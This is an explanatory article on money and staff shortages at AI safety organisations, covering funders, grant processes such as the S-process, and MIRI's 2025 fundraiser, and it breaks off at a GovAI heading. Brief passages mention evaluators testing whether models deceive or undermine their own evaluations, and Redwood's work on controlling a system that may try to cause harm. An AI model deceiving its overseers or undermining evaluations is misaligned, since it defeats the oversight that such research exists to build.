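# What AI alignment organisations lack in money and people, and how individuals can contribute

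## The organisations and the question of what they lack

AI alignment is the work of making artificial intelligence systems pursue what their makers and users intend. It is part of AI safety, the wider field of preventing severe harm from AI. AI safety also covers the security of AI systems and AI governance, which is research and practical work on the laws, standards, institutions and agreements that steer AI. Much of the concern is about systems more capable than any in use today. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the field's oldest organisations, said of AI far smarter than all humans that "we don't know how to do that safely" (TVW, *The AI Regulation Debate*, 2026). Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, thinks the risk of an AI takeover is overblown and worries more about centralised control of the technology.

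More than a hundred organisations now work on AI safety, and people in and around them disagree about what holds them back. The suggested shortages include money, experienced staff, and people who can judge where money should go or start new organisations. For anyone who wants to help, the value of a donation, a job application or a new organisation depends on what is scarce.

### What the organisations do and who pays for it

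Independent research nonprofits study how to make AI systems safe and have no product to sell. MIRI, founded in 2000, worked for much of its history on the mathematics of idealised agents, then turned to public argument and policy work in 2024. Redwood Research, in Berkeley, works on "AI control", which means ways of getting useful work out of an AI system safely even if the system is trying to cause harm. FAR.AI combines technical research with field-building, which means recruiting and training people and connecting them with employers and donors. Donations pay for most of this work. Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker called Open Philanthropy until 2025, helped Redwood get started and still funds it, according to Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*. According to a second-hand record of grants in Longterm Wiki (2026), Coefficient Giving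 in 2025 recommended $28.7 million over three years for FAR.AI.

Governance institutes work on rules rather than models. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), which began in Oxford in 2018, publishes research for governments and companies and trains people who go on to policy jobs. Most of its income also comes from philanthropy.

Evaluators measure what AI systems can do and whether they behave as intended. METR, also in Berkeley, tests whether models can complete long tasks alone, exploit weaknesses in computer systems or undermine their own evaluations, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*. Apollo Research, in London, does related work focused on deception. In one recent study, METR's researchers had deep access to Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, to find out how much AI was speeding up its research.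 Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* gives their central estimate as progress at about twice the earlier rate, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic redacted part of the analysis. Evaluators need the companies' cooperation but have reason to avoid relying on their money. METR is funded mainly by private philanthropy and accepts free computing credits from the large AI companies but no cash, according to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*.

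Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have their own safety teams. These teams develop training methods, study what happens inside models and test new models before release, often working on systems that nobody outside the company has seen. The companies pay the teams' salaries from revenue and investors' capital, so almost none of the funding comes from charitable donors.

Governments have entered the field more recently. The British government set up the UK AI Security Institute in 2023, and the institute tests advanced models and supports outside research. Taxpayers fund the institute, but philanthropies and companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft also back its Alignment Project, a research fund of over £27 million. That figure comes from the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a running digest of donors by Manifund, a charitable grants platform.

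Training programmes supply the field with people, usually through fellowships, which are paid, mentored programmes of some months that train participants and test their suitability for the work. *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships* (Garg) examines the projects offered by four programmes: MATS, SPAR, Pivotal and AI Safety Camp. *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (Larkin, 2026) covers a wider set of routes that pay a stipend, cover costs or charge nothing. Most of these routes require neither a doctorate nor earlier publications. Philanthropic grants are an important source of their funding.

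Advocacy groups try to change laws and public opinion. In *It's still up to us in 2027*, Rodriguez names Encode and the Secure AI Project, which push for state laws in the United States, and the Midas Project, which tells the public what AI companies are doing. PauseAI campaigns to halt development of the most powerful systems. Many organisations fit more than one of these descriptions. The Center for AI Safety, which published *Field Building Projects*, runs workshops, competitions and fellowships alongside its own research and advocacy.

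### Legal forms

An organisation's legal form determines what kind of money it can take and how it can spend it. Most American nonprofits in the field are 501(c)(3) organisations, named after the section of the tax code that governs them. Donors can deduct their gifts from taxable income. In exchange, the organisation may lobby only a little and may not support or oppose candidates for office. If it opts for the fixed spending test, it can spend at most $1 million a year on lobbying, however large it grows.

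A 501(c)(4) organisation may lobby freely and take some part in elections, but its donors cannot deduct their gifts. A group that wants to do research and also lobby for a bill in Congress will often set up both a 501(c)(3) and a 501(c)(4) and keep their accounts separate.

A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests against a public purpose stated in its charter. Anthropic is one, and so is OpenAI's operating company, in which the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation holds a large stake. Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, an ordinary listed company. Money put into a public benefit corporation is an investment, not a tax-deductible gift, even if the company's safety team does good with it.

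### What it means to be short of money or of people

An organisation is funding-constrained when one more dollar would add more to its work than one more suitable person. It is talent-constrained when it has money for more staff but cannot find people it wants to hire. Both terms describe what more money or another person would add now, regardless of how rich the organisation is overall.

Money and people are hard to compare directly, so it helps to use the cost of a post. Suppose a post costs $200,000 a year, and an organisation's director can have either $200,000 and no new candidate, or a good candidate whose salary must come out of money already in the bank. The director's choice shows whether the organisation is short of money or of people, though the answer can change with the next hire.

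An invented institute shows how. It wants a new team of one experienced research lead and three junior researchers, at $200,000 each, and has $200,000 to spare. Four hundred people apply. Twelve could do the junior work under daily guidance, none could lead, and nobody already on the staff has time to guide anyone. The number of people the institute can usefully hire depends on both the money and the lead:

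| Spare money | No suitable lead | A suitable lead |
|---|---|---|
| $200,000 | 0 hires | 1 hire |
| $800,000 | 0 hires | 4 hires |

Without a lead, the institute could not use an extra $600,000 to hire anyone. Once it finds a lead, its spare money goes on that person's salary, leaving it $600,000 short of what it needs to pay the juniors. To have its team, it needs both more money and a person it has not found. Meanwhile, the four hundred applicants, including the twelve who could have done useful work, have good reason to think the field is full.

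*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (Zurek, 2026), a survey of published material on hiring, reports that many openings for generalists, who do operations, management or programme work rather than research, attract hundreds of applicants, almost none of whom meet expectations. Zurek's evidence for this is anecdotal, and she had been in the field for only four months. She has more evidence on research hiring. Many fellowships accept fewer than 3 per cent of applicants, while employers struggle to find senior researchers who could supervise the people the fellowships train.

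Money can also bring in more people over time. Higher pay may draw an experienced researcher out of a company, and a fellowship that a donor funds this year may produce a colleague in a few years. So "talent-constrained" always means short of people at the pay on offer and the standard the employer sets. That pay is not always low. METR has advertised posts at up to $503,000 a year, and its head, Beth Barnes, told Business Insider that it could raise the money to grow many times over but was limited by the supply of people. The Chinese finance site 金融界 relayed the interview in *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026). Lowering the standard would fill the posts, but whether more work got done would depend on how much supervision the new staff needed and who was there to give it.

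### How many people work in the field

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), the most detailed recent count, estimates about 1,100 full-time equivalents, with some 600 in technical work and 500 in governance, advocacy and other non-technical work. The same author estimated 400 for 2022. The fitted trend for technical staff alone is growth of 21 per cent a year. The organisations are small, and in the 2025 lists GovAI has 40 people, METR 31, Apollo Research 19 and Redwood 10.

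These figures are rough, and they overcount some people and miss others. The author found organisations with web searches and an AI research tool, then estimated each one's size from its website. Apart Research appears twice in the technical list, once with 10 staff and once with 40. The non-technical list includes 25 people at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, but a reader from the centre thought that perhaps a quarter of its work belonged there. Another reader objected that the method effectively counts people at organisations that call themselves safety organisations, so it misses many academics who do the same work under another name. He expected the omissions to outweigh the overcounting.

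The 2025 lists seem to leave out many safety staff at the companies. They count 85 technical staff at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI together, plus 20 governance staff at Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Olson (2026) made her own rough count in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*. According to Mentat's summary of her column, *Safety's rounding error*, she found about 373 people working on safety among more than 11,000 employees at those three companies and xAI, or 3.4 per cent, with about 200 of them at OpenAI. The count is uncertain because there is no agreed definition of a safety job at a company, but using it instead of the lists' 105 would raise the total to nearly 1,400.

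No reliable headcount for 2026 exists. When Zurek looked in April, the latest estimate she considered high-quality was from 2023, by Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours. That estimate is now too old to use, because hiring and funding have both grown a good deal since then. She also expected research fellowships to graduate between 2,000 and 2,500 people in 2026 alone, more than the entire 2025 count. Any total for the end of 2026 therefore depends heavily on how many of those graduates have found work in the field and whether the rest are counted.

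### How the diagnosis moved

In MIRI's early years there was very little money for this work. Effective altruism, a movement of people who try to direct their money and careers to where they do the most good, had very little money too, though it later supplied much of the field's funding and staff. In 80,000 Hours' *Benjamin Todd on what the effective altruism community most needs*, Todd recalls that around 2012 many people were interested but hardly any had money. 80,000 Hours paid salaries of about £15,000 a year when it started. The natural advice then was to earn to give, which meant taking a well-paid job and donating much of the income.

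Money began to arrive in 2015, when Elon Musk gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute for AI safety research. Open Philanthropy also began a programme of grants, which included $30 million for OpenAI in 2017. The advice to individuals changed as well. 80,000 Hours' *Why you should focus more on talent gaps, not funding gaps* (2015) urged readers to think less about donations and more about the work they could do themselves.

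Many people took "talent gap" to mean that employers would welcome any talented person. *The career and the community* (2019) calls the phrase very misleading and reports that capable people, especially recent graduates, became disillusioned when they could not get jobs. 80,000 Hours had already published a correction, *Think twice before talking about 'talent gaps'*, which explains that fields almost always lack people with particular skills rather than talented people in general. This distinction is useful because it explains how vacancies and rejected applicants can coexist for years.

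In 2022 organisations lost money they had been counting on when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founder had become a major donor, collapsed. Funding later grew strongly again. Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, and $351 million in 2025, according to Manifund. The amounts in Manifund's table of donors add up to roughly $570 million for 2025 and an expected $1.85 billion for 2026. Those totals count some money twice, and the 2026 figure includes $1 billion that Coefficient has allocated to catastrophic risks in general, so the rise for AI safety alone is smaller, though still steep.

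By late 2026 the prevailing view was again that organisations mainly lacked people. Rodriguez, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, told listeners that many organisations cannot grow as fast as they need to because they lack the right staff, and that there is "serious money waiting for good projects". She also warned them that they might apply and hear nothing back. She discloses that her employer receives much of its funding from Coefficient, so its view of the field is that of an organisation close to the largest donor. METR's staff numbers fit her account. It listed 31 people in 2025 and 35 in August 2026, although it was able to raise more money. But donors are eager to fund METR. Zurek points out that Coefficient, which probably supplies well over half of the philanthropic money in AI safety, does not fund whole groups of projects because of constraints on its own position. Organisations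 in those groups may still find it harder to raise money than to hire.

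## How donors' money reaches the organisations

Most of the money for independent AI safety organisations comes from a few very rich donors. It usually passes through an intermediary, which decides who should get it. Some intermediaries employ grantmakers to find, assess and recommend projects. Others collect recommendations from outside experts, or give individuals a budget to award at their own discretion. The method affects how long an organisation waits for an answer, how much money it might get and how many people it has to convince.

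### The main funders

Manifund's bulletin of November 2026 covers thirteen funders. The table gives its figures in millions of dollars.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | What it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 | Grantmaker for Cari Tuna, Dustin Moskovitz and other donors |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 | Nonprofit with a large stake in OpenAI |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 | Adviser to large donors, with some funds of its own |
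| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 | Swiss nonprofit, formerly Polaris Ventures |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | 100 | Pooled fund of more than a dozen donors |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 64 | Grant rounds for Jaan Tallinn and, since 2026, Moskovitz |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 45 | Platform on which several donors fund projects together |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | 15 | 40 | Multi-donor fund for urgent gaps |
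| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 20 | Science foundation of Eric and Wendy Schmidt |
| BlueDot Impact | 0 | 11 | Training organisation that also makes small grants |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | no figure | 10 | Fund of the German investor Jan Beckers |
| Manifund | 6 | 8 | Public platform for proposals and regranting |
| Transformative AI Fund | 1.2 | 4 | Successor to the Long-Term Future Fund, whose 2025 giving appears here |
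| **Sum of the rows** | **566** | **1,852** | |

Coefficient Giving accounts for about 72 per cent of the table's total for 2025 and 54 per cent for 2026. The totals and shares are calculated from Manifund's figures, which Manifund describes as "often best guesses based on public info".

Some of the guesses are large enough to affect the funders' shares. The OpenAI Foundation said in June 2026 that it was finalising more than $130 million in grants for what it calls AI resilience, but by 1 November it had not published a list of them. Without the $250 million assumed for the foundation, Coefficient's expected share for 2026 would be 62 per cent. Longview's $200 million comes from a hiring page that it has since taken down. The $40 million for the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund comes from private communications, while the estimate in Manifund's grants database is $25 million. A smaller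 problem is that the Survival and Flourishing Fund also pays for work outside AI. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) puts about $29 million of that year's $34.33 million under AI.

The rows also overlap. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund made $2.77 million of its grants through Manifund between January and October 2026, about 39 per cent of the money Manifund moved in that time. Three of the rows include money from Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. He and his wife, Tuna, provide most of Coefficient's money, and in 2026 he put $29 million into the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main round and planned to put about $5 million into the first round of Lightcone Commons. The field therefore depends on the couple somewhat more than Coefficient's share alone suggests.

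The table omits some other funding entirely. Manifund leaves out the Future of Life Institute, which made eight grants worth $7.08 million in 2025. The table also excludes government programmes and the AI companies' spending on their own safety teams.

### Why Coefficient's totals differ

Coefficient Giving's own totals, $168 million for 2024 and $351 million for 2025, cover only technical AI safety, security and field-building. It expects to pass $1 billion in 2026, and in August it committed $352 million, about as much as in all of 2025. Coefficient's post gives the $1 billion figure for the AI work and counts biosecurity separately, at more than $150 million so far in 2026. Manifund instead describes the $1 billion as an allocation to catastrophic risks in general.

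The table's $409 million for 2025 comes from a different calculation. Manifund used two of Coefficient's public grant lists, adding 189 grants worth $324.3 million from its Navigating Transformative AI Fund to 43 worth $85 million from a fund for global catastrophic risks. The second fund has a broader remit, so the total may include grants that Coefficient would not count as AI safety.

The public lists are also far from complete. The Navigating Transformative AI list for 2025 totals less than the $351 million that Coefficient says it committed to only part of its AI work. The gap is much wider for 2026, where three announced grants are missing: $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving; more than $70 million for Redwood Research; and $10 million for an institute that the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman is setting up. These total at least $240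 million, about as much as the list showed for the year so far. Coefficient also adds grants late and seems to change the dates or categories of some. The 2025 total for its catastrophic risks fund fell by $12 million in two weeks.

Coefficient's own totals are the better guide to how much it is giving, but they count commitments, which organisations may spend over several years. Redwood's grant covers two years, and Epoch AI, which tracks progress in AI, is to receive $68 million over three, or about $23 million a year. The rise in commitments from $351 million to more than $1 billion therefore does not mean that organisations' yearly spending is tripling.

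### Staff investigation at Coefficient Giving

At Coefficient, a grant usually begins with a staff member looking for promising work, rather than with an application. The grantmaker talks to the people involved, investigates their plans and recommends an amount. Someone else at Coefficient then has to approve the grant.

Before 2026, Coefficient Giving's investigations took longer, and its decisions went through more steps and were made further from the person who knew the project best. George Rosenfeld and Ryan Fugate led an effort in spring 2026 to speed this up. A typical grant now needs the active approval of only one person besides the investigator, and Coefficient Giving has dropped steps that caused delay, especially for grants that clearly meet its standard. It approved the money for Tsimerman's institute 12 days after the first conversation. The post gives no average time from before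 or after the change, so this was presumably one of its quickest decisions. Groups that apply through its open call for training programmes, events and similar work can expect an answer within three months.

The grants have also become larger. Most of the grants above $20 million that Coefficient has made for catastrophic risks date from 2026. Its grantmakers encourage trusted organisations to ask for more money, including for higher salaries and computing power. In September it launched Project Tailwind, a call for founders of new AI safety organisations, which offers between $200,000, for a first attempt, and more than $200 million, for an organisation ready to grow.

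Coefficient gives two reasons for moving quickly. Many experts now expect AI to transform society sooner than they once did. Coefficient also expects other donors to bring in a lot of new money, and organisations need time to hire and plan before they can use it well. It says the main limit on its own impact is staff time, not money.

An organisation can now get a great deal of money in a few weeks if it convinces one Coefficient grantmaker and one approver, but it has few comparable funders to turn to if it doesn't. The average grant in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 main round was about $550,000, so matching the grant to Resolution would take nearly 300 of them.

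Coefficient also invests in for-profit companies. According to Manifund, Coefficient and Good Ventures (Tuna and Moskovitz's foundation) normally donate the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation so that Coefficient has no financial interest in companies that its AI policy grants might affect.

### The S-process

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) relies on part-time outsiders instead of staff grantmakers. Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn has paid for its grants since 2019. SFF calls its method the S-process, short for "simulation process", and describes it in the *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025).

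Applicants usually start by asking for a speculation grant, a quick grant that any one of about 40 people can approve. Each of these people has a budget of roughly $400,000 to $500,000 for such grants. An applicant who receives one is guaranteed a place in the main round.

In that round, recommenders (twelve in both 2025 and 2026) study the applications. For each applicant they want to support, they draw a curve, called a marginal utility function, showing how valuable the next dollar would be at each level of funding. The curve normally slopes downwards because an organisation pays for its most important needs first. The recommenders discuss the applications and revise their curves. The funder draws similar curves for the recommenders, to show how much further money to entrust to each. Software combines all the curves into a set of grants, and the funder can make final changes.

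In *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) explains the calculation as a game in which recommenders take turns, each giving some money to the applicant they value most, taking into account what everyone has already given.

Suppose there are two recommenders, Ana and Ben, and two applicants, a research lab and a training course. The funder trusts Ana and Ben equally and lets each direct $200,000. They rate the value of each further $100,000 as follows:

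| Money the applicant receives | Ana: lab | Ana: course | Ben: lab | Ben: course |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First $100,000 | 10 | 5 | 8 | 7 |
| Second $100,000 | 6 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Third $100,000 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

1. Ana goes first and gives $100,000 to the lab, which she rates at 10.
2. Ben would also have started with the lab, but it already has its first $100,000. He rates its second at 4 and the course's first at 7, so he gives to the course.
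3. Ana rates the lab's second $100,000 at 6 and the course's second at 3, so she gives to the lab.
4. Ben rates the lab's third $100,000 at 1 and the course's second at 5, so he gives to the course.

The lab and the course each end up with $200,000, and would get the same amounts if Ben went first. If Ana and Ben had each ignored what the other was giving, Ana would have given everything to the lab and Ben would have split his money equally. The lab would have received $300,000 and the course $100,000, although both donors think the course's second $100,000 is worth more than the lab's third. The real process works the same way, with far more applicants and much smaller steps.

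Under this system an applicant can do well with only a few strong supporters. In 2025 SFF divided its recommenders into a Main track and two smaller ones, Freedom and Fairness. It recommended $1.607 million for MIRI. Of this, $1.561 million came from the Freedom track and only $46,000 from the Main track, even though MIRI's president, Nate Soares, was a Main track recommender.

GovAI got more than half of its $756,000 through what SFF calls the Synthetic Mean Recommender, a simulated extra recommender that averages the recommenders' curves with equal weight. It can send money to an organisation that many recommenders value but few put first.

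About 28 per cent of the money that SFF recommended in 2025 was in matching pledges, which Tallinn would pay only if the organisation raised money from others. MIRI had already received $215,000 of its recommended amount as a speculation grant, and the remaining $1.392 million was a matching pledge. Some grants pass through another charity. AI Safety Camp's $200,000 was to go to Ashgro, a nonprofit that receives money for projects without a charity of their own.

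SFF also published *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025), a list for other donors of grants that its recommenders would have made with more money.

### The 2026 round and its disputes

In 2026 Moskovitz joined Tallinn as a funder of the main round of the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), the first time SFF had run a round for more than one funder. The round's 115 recommended grants totalled $63.13 million, with $34.10 million from Tallinn and $29.03 million from Moskovitz. That was more than twice the top of SFF's estimate of $14–28 million. SFF had expected the Main track to have by far the largest budget, at $10–20 million. Recommended grants came to $31.22 million in the Freedom track, against an estimate of $2–4 million, and $13.49 million in the Main track.

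SFF's recommenders had about 200 applications to review, up from about 120 the year before, and SFF expected the work to take 30 hours. One recommender published a long criticism, *SFF is very suboptimal*, complaining that the work took much more than 30 hours, the software was full of bugs and applicants waited five months between the deadline and a decision.

The post also questions whether the curves showed what recommenders thought. One experienced recommender had drawn curves implying that no applicant could make good use of more than $1.7 million, then changed some of them after the author objected. A commenter who thought he might be that recommender said the limit had made more sense in context, but agreed with the post overall.

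It also criticises recommenders for paying too little attention to an organisation's runway (how long its reserves would last) and to what other donors would do. If SFF gives $500,000 to an organisation whose budget Coefficient is ready to fill, Coefficient may give $500,000 less. The grant would then free up money for Coefficient and leave the organisation no richer. SFF's money makes more difference at organisations that Coefficient will not fund.

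Survival and Flourishing Corp, which runs the rounds, corrected some details in a reply. Recommenders had to skim all the applications but form opinions on only 50, and people with speculation budgets had approved more than $8 million in April and May, so some applicants did not have to wait. The critic still thought SFF's grants achieved more than half of what a better system could do with the same money, though that is a guess. Mowshowitz, who has been a recommender four times, found the specific criticisms valid but viewed the process more favourably. Before SFF announced how large the round had become, he wrote that he would have been happy to see his choices receive vastly more money than the round was going to have.

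A separate dispute arose during the round when SFF introduced rules intended to keep it from funding a large share of advocacy projects. The rules confused recommenders and applicants. Ethan Ashkie, who runs Survival and Flourishing Corp, admitted in September that the process had caused confusion, delays and a backlash from some evaluators. Some applications that evaluators wanted to fund did not go forward. Manifund reports that the corporation does not want to work with people who spread messages advocating violence, or to recommend work likely to inflame public debate about AI.

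For contested grants, the corporation asked nine outside organisations for their opinions. It later said it had wrongly described this panel as able to approve or veto grants. SFF has named four of the panel's members, including the Center for AI Safety, FAR.AI and the Foundation for American Innovation, and it recommended all three for grants in 2025. Organisations that depend on SFF were therefore advising it on whether to fund others.

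A published recommendation does not guarantee a grant. On 3 October SFF withdrew its recommendation for John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, saying he had made public statements contrary to its values. He had already received a speculation grant.

### Lightcone Commons

Oliver Habryka, who heads the nonprofit Lightcone Infrastructure and helped develop the S-process software, launched Lightcone Commons in July 2026. It uses much the same method as SFF but is open to any donor giving away at least $100,000 a year. It has no grant budget of its own. Donors can follow the recommendations of evaluators they trust, choose projects themselves or do both.

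Everyone on the platform ranks what they would fund. When several funders want to support the same project, they share the cost in proportion to their total budgets. Suppose one funder has $3 million and wants a project to receive up to $100,000, while another has $1 million and wants it to receive up to $150,000. They split the first $100,000 three to one, so the first pays $75,000 and the second $25,000. The second then pays the remaining $50,000 alone, which brings its total to $75,000 as well.

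Habryka designed the platform to avoid some of SFF's problems. Evaluators do not have to look at every application or attend meetings, and applicants do not need a speculation grant first. Nobody can veto another funder's grant. Donors can also give a trusted person a budget for immediate grants. If a project funded this way wins money in the next round, the first part of that money refills the budget.

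The platform charges funders 3 per cent on top of their grants and pays evaluators another 2 per cent of the money they direct, with discounts for large funders. An evaluator who directs $2 million would earn $40,000 at the full rate. One evaluator, whose *Lightcone Commons* (2026) describes grant choices on the platform, uses the fee to pay for research as well as their own time. The fee makes serious evaluation worthwhile, but it also gives evaluators a financial reason to encourage giving, even when waiting might be wiser.

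The first round grew from an expected $15–25 million to about $45 million. Tallinn had offered $10 million if others gave the same amount. By 1 November Lightcone Commons had not published the results, but Manifold Markets, a prediction market, had announced a $275,000 grant from the round. Habryka wants to move to monthly rounds and cut the average wait to two or three weeks, compared with the five months that applicants waited for SFF in 2026.

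### Regranting at Manifund

At Manifund, applicants post public proposals. Donors can fund a project directly or give money to a regrantor, who uses their own judgement to decide which projects to fund with it. The regrantor does not need to persuade a committee, and the money can arrive within days.

Manifund moves small sums compared with the larger funders. It moved about $5.9 million to 144 projects in 2025 and $7.05 million to about 167 projects between January and October 2026, an average of just over $40,000 per project in both periods. One of its regrantors, Marcus Abramovitch, runs the $500,000 Falcon Fund, which mainly makes grants of $25,000 to $150,000 and aims to decide within a week.

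Regranting suits small, urgent projects whose value one well-informed person can judge. However, nobody else has to check that person's judgement. Public proposals also work poorly for some projects, such as research on security weaknesses that the researchers want to keep confidential.

A related experiment suggests that more small projects are worth funding than this kind of money can cover. The website grantmaking.ai, which Manifund hosts, had $1 million to give away in a round that closed in July 2026. Reviewers endorsed 91 of the 581 applications, and 33 received funding.

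### The end of the Long-Term Future Fund

The Long-Term Future Fund was one of the main sources of small grants to researchers and new projects. Between 2017 and 2026 it made more than 820 grants totalling just under $35 million, an average of about $43,000. EA Funds, which ran it, closed it in August 2026.

Its grantmaking had already fallen sharply, from $5–6 million a year until 2024 to only 20 grants, worth $1.2 million, in 2025. Its departing managers partly blamed institutional difficulties with grants to individuals, for-profit companies and projects close to policy. Of the $3.7 million it had left, about $2.8 million was for existing applicants, mostly through Lightcone Commons, and about $0.9 million went to start a successor.

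That successor is the Transformative AI Fund, which Lowe Lundin heads full-time. It plans to make grants mostly below $150,000, and rarely above $300,000, for technical AI safety, AI governance and supporting work such as field-building. EA Funds argues that large donors will soon have more money than the field's existing organisations can use, so someone must help new ones start. Large funders often find it impractical to assess a request for $25,000, but that sum can decide whether a pilot project happens. EA Funds expects most of its grants to achieve little and a few to achieve a great deal.

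EA Funds is using this argument to raise money, so it has an interest in making the need look large. But its starting budget is certainly small. At the old fund's average grant size, $1 million would pay for about 23 grants. By 1 November, none of the new fund's grants had appeared in its public database. Meanwhile, BlueDot Impact has taken over much of the small-grant work. It has made 1,276 grants worth $9.15 million so far, nearly all in 2026.

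### Government money

Governments mostly pay for outside research through competitions on topics they choose. The clearest example is the UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project. Its public and private backers do not publish what each contributed, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the money comes from taxpayers. The British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency joined Google DeepMind, Schmidt Sciences and others in a call for research on the safety of interacting AI systems. The partners offered up to $10 million in total, with grants of up to $1 million over one or two years.

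Companies sometimes contribute computing power instead of cash. In October 2026 Nvidia promised computing power worth $250 million over five years for British research on the safety and security of AI agents. That can relieve a shortage of computing power, but a research group cannot pay salaries with it.

Manifund lists AI Forge, a joint US programme of the defence research agency DARPA and the National Science Foundation that supports research on how AI models work internally and how to control them. The second round offers one-year awards of about $1.5 million, nearly three times SFF's average grant in 2026. Only American universities can apply, so an independent nonprofit such as Redwood or METR could benefit only by working with one.

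## What MIRI, GovAI and Anthropic need

In December 2025 MIRI was asking the public to help it raise $6 million, and within a few months it had enough to run for about three years. GovAI doubled its spending in 2025 and received more than 200 applications for each fellowship place. Anthropic has investors and customers, so it does not need donations.

### MIRI

From 2000 to about 2022, MIRI mainly did technical research on how to build AI smarter than humans without causing a catastrophe. MIRI (2025) now argues that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone on Earth, and that countries must agree to halt the race to build one.

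MIRI's communications team has about seven full-time staff, including the president, Nate Soares, and a co-founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky. In 2025 the team mostly promoted Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which reached number seven on the New York Times nonfiction list. The Technical Governance Team works out how a halt could operate in practice. Its researchers have studied whether governments could monitor the computing power used for the most advanced AI, and have helped draft an international agreement. They also advise officials and supervise junior researchers. MIRI still supports a small amount of technical alignment research.

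It is hard to tell how well the campaign is working. Members of Congress told MIRI that the book had influenced their thinking, but MIRI thinks it is too early to assess the book's effect with confidence. MIRI wants to hire someone to measure which arguments and kinds of communication are effective. The book has cost far more to produce and promote than it has brought in, so it does not pay for the campaign.

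MIRI expected to spend about $7.1 million in 2025. It spent between $5.4 million and $7.7 million a year from 2019 to 2024, so the change of strategy has not made it much more expensive to run. Its median projection for 2026 was $8 million, with about $3.2 million for outreach, $2.6 million for operations and $2.3 million for research, which includes most of the governance work. Roughly two-thirds of the total pays for people. MIRI thought it could spend more than $10 million if it grew faster.

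MIRI aims to keep at least two years' spending in reserve, so that it can hire people and start long projects without worrying about the next year's income. At $8 million a year, that means $16 million. It expected to finish 2025 with $10 million, so it set out to raise the other $6 million in its first fundraiser for six years. Gifts in 2020 and 2021 had made fundraisers unnecessary until then.

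MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports that about 350 donors gave $1.8 million. The Survival and Flourishing Fund matched the first $1.6 million, bringing the total to $3.4 million, or 57 per cent of the goal. Donors had given only $515,000 before 25 December, then gave $582,000 on 31 December. MIRI's first count in January put donations at just over $1.6 million, barely enough to secure the full match.

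MIRI had not known whether people who once funded its mathematical research would also fund a public campaign, but 155 returning donors gave 62 per cent of the $1.8 million. Another 195 people gave for the first time. MIRI thinks falling cryptocurrency prices late in 2025 may have reduced gifts, because donors with money in cryptocurrency had given generously in earlier booms.

In January 2026 an anonymous donor offered $2.9 million to complete the goal. Dustin Moskovitz gave $10 million shortly afterwards, more than five times what the 350 donors had given in total. The table, calculated from MIRI's figures, shows how each step changed MIRI's runway, assuming no other income.

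| | Reserves | Runway at $8 million a year | Runway at $10 million a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected at the end of 2025, before the fundraiser | $10.0 million | 15 months | 12 months |
| With the fundraiser and the match | $13.4 million | 20 months | 16 months |
| With the two later gifts | $26.3 million | 39 months | 32 months |

MIRI says it roughly tripled its reserves, which suggests they ended slightly above $26.3 million or started slightly below $10 million. Either way, they went from well short of its two-year goal to comfortably past it.

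The new money may not keep MIRI above its goal for long. If MIRI spends $8 million in 2026 and receives nothing more, it will start 2027 with about $18.3 million, or 27 months of spending. If it spends $10 million instead, it will start 2027 with $16.3 million, which would last less than 20 months at that rate and put MIRI back below its goal a year after the largest gifts.

In December 2025, before those gifts arrived, MIRI did not know whether it would add one or two people to its communications team or many more, partly because of its budget. It wanted someone to follow AI news and coordinate MIRI's response, and someone to stay in touch with allies, journalists and the AI companies' safety teams. For its governance work, it wanted people with policy experience, capable researchers, and writers who could make dense technical ideas readable. It also planned a small research fellowship for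 2026, listed in Opportunities for Youth's *Fellowship Opportunities in AI, Governance, Political Economy, and Computer Science (2026–2027)* (2026).

The two large gifts removed most of that uncertainty. The 2026 projection already included $0.6–1 million for new staff, and $12.9 million would cover hiring on that scale for more than a decade. Finding the right people is harder. Soares, the chief executive Malo Bourgon and the governance researchers have held most of the meetings with policymakers, and MIRI wants more people who can speak for it. Few people can do this well, because it requires understanding the technical argument, persuading officials who may never have heard it and being willing to defend a position that many experts reject.

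A suitable recruit therefore probably helps MIRI more than a gift equal to their salary. A $5,000 donation covers about five and a half hours of MIRI's spending at $8 million a year. In December 2025, it could bring in another $5,000 from the match and make a new post easier to afford. After the two large gifts, the same donation would mostly add to a reserve that MIRI does not expect to use for years. The main argument for giving anyway is that MIRI can spend money on a public campaign, such as on advertising or videos, without hiring many people. MIRI had set aside $1.2 million for outreach programmes in 2026, and a donor who thought such work effective could reasonably want it to spend more.

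### GovAI

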